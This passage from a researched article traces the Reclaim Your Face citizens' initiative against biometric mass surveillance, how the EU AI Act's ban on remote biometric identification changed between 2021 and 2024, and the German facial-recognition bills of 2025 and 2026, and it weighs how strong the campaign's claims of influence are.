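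The coalition also had less reason to concentrate on signatures once the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, because it could now try to amend a bill. Diego Naranjo, one of the initiative's two representatives, said in 2025, after the initiative had missed its target: "The ECI was the tool — the goal was the campaign." But Digitale Gesellschaft's report for 2022 called the million signatures a central goal of the campaign, and EDRi had asked supporters to help make Reclaim Your Face the seventh successful ECI.

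In Germany, the initiative also competed for attention with opposition to "Chatkontrolle" ("chat control"), an EU proposal to search private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Digitale Gesellschaft, which had two paid staff, wrote that its work in 2022 focused clearly on this proposal. That spring it started a campaign against the proposal with the Chaos Computer Club and Digitalcourage, so the three groups leading the German signature drive took on another large campaign in its final months. This may have reduced the number of signatures collected at the end. Neither this campaign nor the AI Act can have caused the collapse a year earlier, because the pace had already dropped to a fifth of what the coalition needed three weeks before the Commission proposed the Act.

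## How the initiative figured in EU debates

Because the initiative fell short of one million signatures, the Commission did not have to respond to it and the European Parliament did not have to hold a hearing. Any influence had to come through lobbying and publicity. Six weeks after collection opened, the coalition cited the signatures gathered by then in a letter to the Commission.

### Two open letters

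On 1 April 2021, three weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Digitalcourage and 51 other organisations wrote to Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner. They asked for the proposal to explicitly ban biometric mass surveillance. They pointed out that over 43,500 EU citizens had already signed the initiative, but most of the letter, which Statewatch published, was legal argument. One example came from Italy, where campaigners had forced the authorities in Como to shut down a surveillance system, but the same use then appeared in Turin.

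The second letter went to members of the European Parliament on 10 May 2022, when they were preparing amendments to the AI Act. It is available from ARTICLE 19 (2022), a free-speech organisation that signed it with 52 others, including Digitalcourage. The signatories cited "over 70,000" EU citizens and asked for three changes to the Commission's draft:

- extend the ban to private companies as well as public bodies;
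- prohibit retrospective as well as live identification;
- delete all the exceptions.

They also defined "remote" to cover cameras far enough away to scan several people, some of whom might not know about it, even if a sign warned of the cameras. Unlocking a phone or using a passport gate would stay legal. This definition was easier to turn into law than the initiative's own wording, which referred to "indiscriminate" use.

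The signatories did not mention in either letter that the initiative needed a million signatures. They cited the totals as evidence of public concern. Signatures from 70,000 people are reasonable evidence of that, but modest in a union of some 450 million.

### The ban in the AI Act, from 2021 to 2024

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 prohibited only live identification by the police, with the three exceptions described earlier. The ban did not cover private companies, and the proposal classed retrospective identification as high-risk.

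The EU's data protection authorities went much further in their joint opinion of 18 June 2021, which came closer to the initiative's demand than any other official text. They wanted a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces by face, gait, voice or other features, in any context. The ban would have covered companies and recordings too. They also wanted to ban almost all emotion recognition, as well as systems that sort people by ethnicity, sex, or political or sexual orientation.

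On 6 October 2021 the European Parliament voted 377 to 248 for a resolution on AI in criminal law. Parliament called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. It also asked the Commission to stop funding research likely to lead to such surveillance, a demand the organisers had made in their annex but could not register. It asked only for a moratorium on police face recognition in general, with an exception for identifying victims of crime. The resolution was not binding and did not seek to ban private surveillance.

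Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. According to Reclaim Your Face, both announced their support for a ban in May 2022, after campaigners met key members and delivered their letter. Tudorache called remote biometric identification "clearly highly intrusive" and promised to table amendments for a more comprehensive ban.

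The Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 met two of the letter's three requests in full. Its ban on live identification applied to everyone, including private companies, and had no exceptions. The position also banned retrospective identification, except when the police had a judge's approval to search for someone in connection with a serious crime already committed. It also banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

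The ban on such databases survived the negotiations with the member states' governments, but the complete ban on live identification did not. Like the Commission's draft, the final AI Act prohibits live identification only for law enforcement, and its three exceptions closely follow the draft's. The police may now search for any missing person, not only for children, but they may search for crime victims only in cases of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. For suspects, the listed crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three.

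In an emergency, the police can still start before they have approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. As in the draft, they may use an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it. Each country can also adopt stricter rules.

The conditions for retrospective identification are looser. Police searching for a suspect in recordings must request approval within 48 hours, but they need none to identify an unknown suspect for the first time. Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026) criticised this gap in *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, a Left party motion in the German parliament. They also objected that the Act does not clearly distinguish "real-time" from "retrospective" identification and that it exempts national security altogether.

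The table compares the final Act with the initiative's demand.

| What the initiative wanted to ban | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Live identification by the police | Prohibited, with three exceptions that each country can choose to allow |
| Retrospective identification | Allowed under conditions |
| Identification by private companies | Not prohibited, but the GDPR still applies |
| Profiling in public spaces | Prohibited for deducing certain traits, such as race, religion or sexual orientation |
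| Emotion recognition | Prohibited at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric identification online | Indiscriminate collection of images for face databases prohibited |
| Development and trials of live identification | Development allowed; police trials in public need to meet the conditions for use |

The Act meets none of these demands in full. It would not prohibit the advertising screens that Digitalcourage opposed in 2017, because its list of traits does not include age or sex. Campaigners still gained something, since the Commission had proposed no ban in its White Paper of February 2020.

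The signatories of the 2022 letter feared that the exceptions would, in practice, provide a legal basis for uses that data protection law already prohibited. The Act does not itself authorise police use, which still requires a national law, but it lists the purposes for which governments can pass one.

### Germany's promise of a ban

The German campaign's first success came in May 2021, when the authorities in Karlsruhe dropped a plan for city-centre cameras that would have analysed passers-by and automatically flagged conspicuous behaviour. Reclaim Your Face credits the local branch of the Chaos Computer Club, which had complained about the project, without mentioning Digitalcourage. The AI Act's rules on remote biometric identification would probably not have stopped the project, since a system can flag behaviour without identifying anyone.

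On 24 November 2021 the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats published their coalition agreement for a new federal government. They promised to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces under European law and rejected the use of biometric recording for surveillance. EDRi reported that Konstantin Macher of Digitalcourage called this "an important milestone for our campaign's objectives". He said he now expected governments to reject practices that "treat every person as a potential criminal". Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club was more cautious and wanted the promise "bound by law".

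The coalition never passed such a law. On the day the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, 17 organisations asked the Bundestag to ban all remote biometric identification in Germany. In the letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), they argued that a national ban was the obvious way to keep the promise, since the EU had not adopted a complete ban.

Six months later, after several terrorist attacks, the same coalition reversed its position and presented a "security package" that would let the police and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees compare photographs and voice recordings with material from across the internet. In Digitale Gesellschaft's *Haltung zeigen* (2024), 21 organisations reminded members of the Bundestag of the coalition agreement. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, blocked the police powers, and the coalition collapsed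 before it could try again. But the migration office did get its power, as GFF, a civil rights group that brings test cases, noted when it criticised later plans (GFF 2026).

### The German bills of 2025 and 2026

The next government, formed by the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, revived the plan in summer 2025. In the Chaos Computer Club's *Alle werden überwacht* (2025), twenty organisations objected that the police could use online face matching as a standard measure, even to find people not suspected of a crime. That summer the state of Hesse also introduced live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station. According to Vogtschmidt and colleagues, this was the first regular use of the technology in Germany.

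The government presented revised bills in spring 2026. Under the drafts that AlgorithmWatch (2026) examined, investigators could compare a suspect's or witness's face with images online to identify or locate that person. The federal police and the Federal Criminal Police Office could also do this to avert dangers. The migration office could search for foreigners without a valid passport. In Humanistische Union's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit*, 14 organisations complained that no judge would have to approve the searches. The police could also outsource the matching to private companies, even outside Europe, which would make it hard to ensure that anyone deleted the data afterwards.

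The AI Act's ban on indiscriminate image collection is a serious obstacle to these bills. An expert report for AlgorithmWatch found in September 2025 that searching for a face online was impracticable without a database. According to Vogtschmidt and colleagues, the Bundestag's research service largely agreed but saw possible ways around the ban. The ban does not cover voices, for example, or databases that the authorities build for a targeted investigation.

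At a Bundestag hearing on 21 September 2026, Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, suggested that the police could instead use a company such as PimEyes. They would then not have to collect the images themselves, which the AI Act prohibits. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, replied that such companies break the AI Act too, so the police would be relying on someone else's violation. The Bundestag's research service had noted that European data protection authorities consider the companies' practice illegal.

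Apart from the police representatives, almost all of the eight experts at the hearing wanted changes, and some wanted the Bundestag to drop the new powers altogether. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal university for public administration, rejected the government's reliance on earlier constitutional rulings about video surveillance and number-plate scanning. He thought online face searches affected more sensitive data and needed stronger safeguards. The bills were apparently still awaiting a final vote in early December 2026.

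Live recognition has advanced further through a separate reform of the Federal Police Act. In July 2026 the Bundestag voted to let the federal police compare biometric data in real time (taz, *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). The vote went wrong, and the Bundestag had to repeat it. On 25 September the reform won the absolute majority it needed (n-tv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026), and the Bundesrat also approved it (*Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*). The Bundestag held the second vote without a debate, on the interior committee's version (Hausding, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026), so live recognition was probably still included. If so, the federal police, who tested it at Südkreuz in 2017, now have the kind of national authorisation that the AI Act requires.

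Digitalcourage's part in the opposition to these laws is hard to trace. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Weg in den Überwachungsstaat* (2026) names it among the groups that strongly criticised the 2026 plans. But Digitalcourage did not sign the two joint letters of 2024, the letter of 2025 or the joint statement of 2026, while the Chaos Computer Club and Digitale Gesellschaft signed all four. Digitalcourage may have preferred to act alone. The alliance Gesichtserkennung stoppen, which Digitalcourage had belonged to in 2020, signed the second letter of 2024.

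AlgorithmWatch, which had been only a partner in the German part of Reclaim Your Face, was now much more prominent. In July 2026 it helped deliver a petition against the surveillance bills with more than 167,000 signatures, according to *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack, 2026). That is more than twice as many as Reclaim Your Face collected across the EU. The comparison is not entirely fair, because an ordinary petition does not have to meet an ECI's strict rules on personal data, but it suggests that many more people were willing to oppose face recognition than the initiative had reached.

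### The campaign's claims of influence, from strongest to weakest

To show its influence, the campaign mostly cites cases where a politician or authority later did what the campaign had asked for. This is weak evidence when many others were asking for the same thing, but some of the claims are more convincing than others.

Karlsruhe is the most convincing example. A local group complained about one project, and the authorities dropped it. But the campaign is the only source for this account, and the signatures had no obvious part in the decision.

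The best case for the campaign's influence at EU level is the Parliament's 2023 position. Campaigners made three specific requests and met the responsible members, and a year later the text included most of what they wanted. The Parliament had already called for a ban on police mass surveillance in 2021. The campaigners probably helped to widen that ban and keep exceptions out, but the governments then restored the exceptions.

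The wording of the German coalition agreement was close to the campaign's demand, and the Social Democrats' youth wing supported the campaign. But German groups had been fighting face recognition at railway stations for years, and the interior ministry had removed the technology from a draft law before the initiative existed. The three lead groups may well have influenced the agreement, but it is much less clear that they needed an ECI to do so.

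The campaign also credits itself with the ban in the Commission's draft of April 2021, writing, "We managed to include in the draft a mention of a ban". The timing gives this some support, because an earlier draft, leaked a week before publication, would only have required authorisation for remote biometric identification. But the Commission had considered a five-year ban before the coalition was founded. In early 2021, 62 civil society groups and 116 members of the European Parliament also called for limits. EDRi was one of the 62, so its own influence is hard to separate from the initiative's. In a letter of 1 April, the coalition itself thanked the Commission for having "so far agreed with the principle of a ban", according to Statewatch's copy. At most, the campaign was one of several sources of pressure.

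There is less reason to credit the campaign with the data protection authorities' opinion, which it lists among its EU successes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, one of the two bodies behind the opinion, had already supported a moratorium on automated recognition in public spaces in June 2020, four months before the coalition formed.

The best-known claim about the initiative, that it was the most politically powerful so far, is also the weakest. Reclaim Your Face described it as "perhaps the most politically powerful" in December 2021, without naming a source. By August 2022 the campaign had dropped the "perhaps" and attributed the phrase "most politically powerful ECI ever" to an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. Anonymous praise is weak evidence, and Right2Water has a strong rival claim. That initiative obtained a formal answer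 from the Commission, which later proposed a revision of EU drinking water law as a follow-up. The revised law took effect in January 2021, the month the Commission registered Reclaim Your Face.
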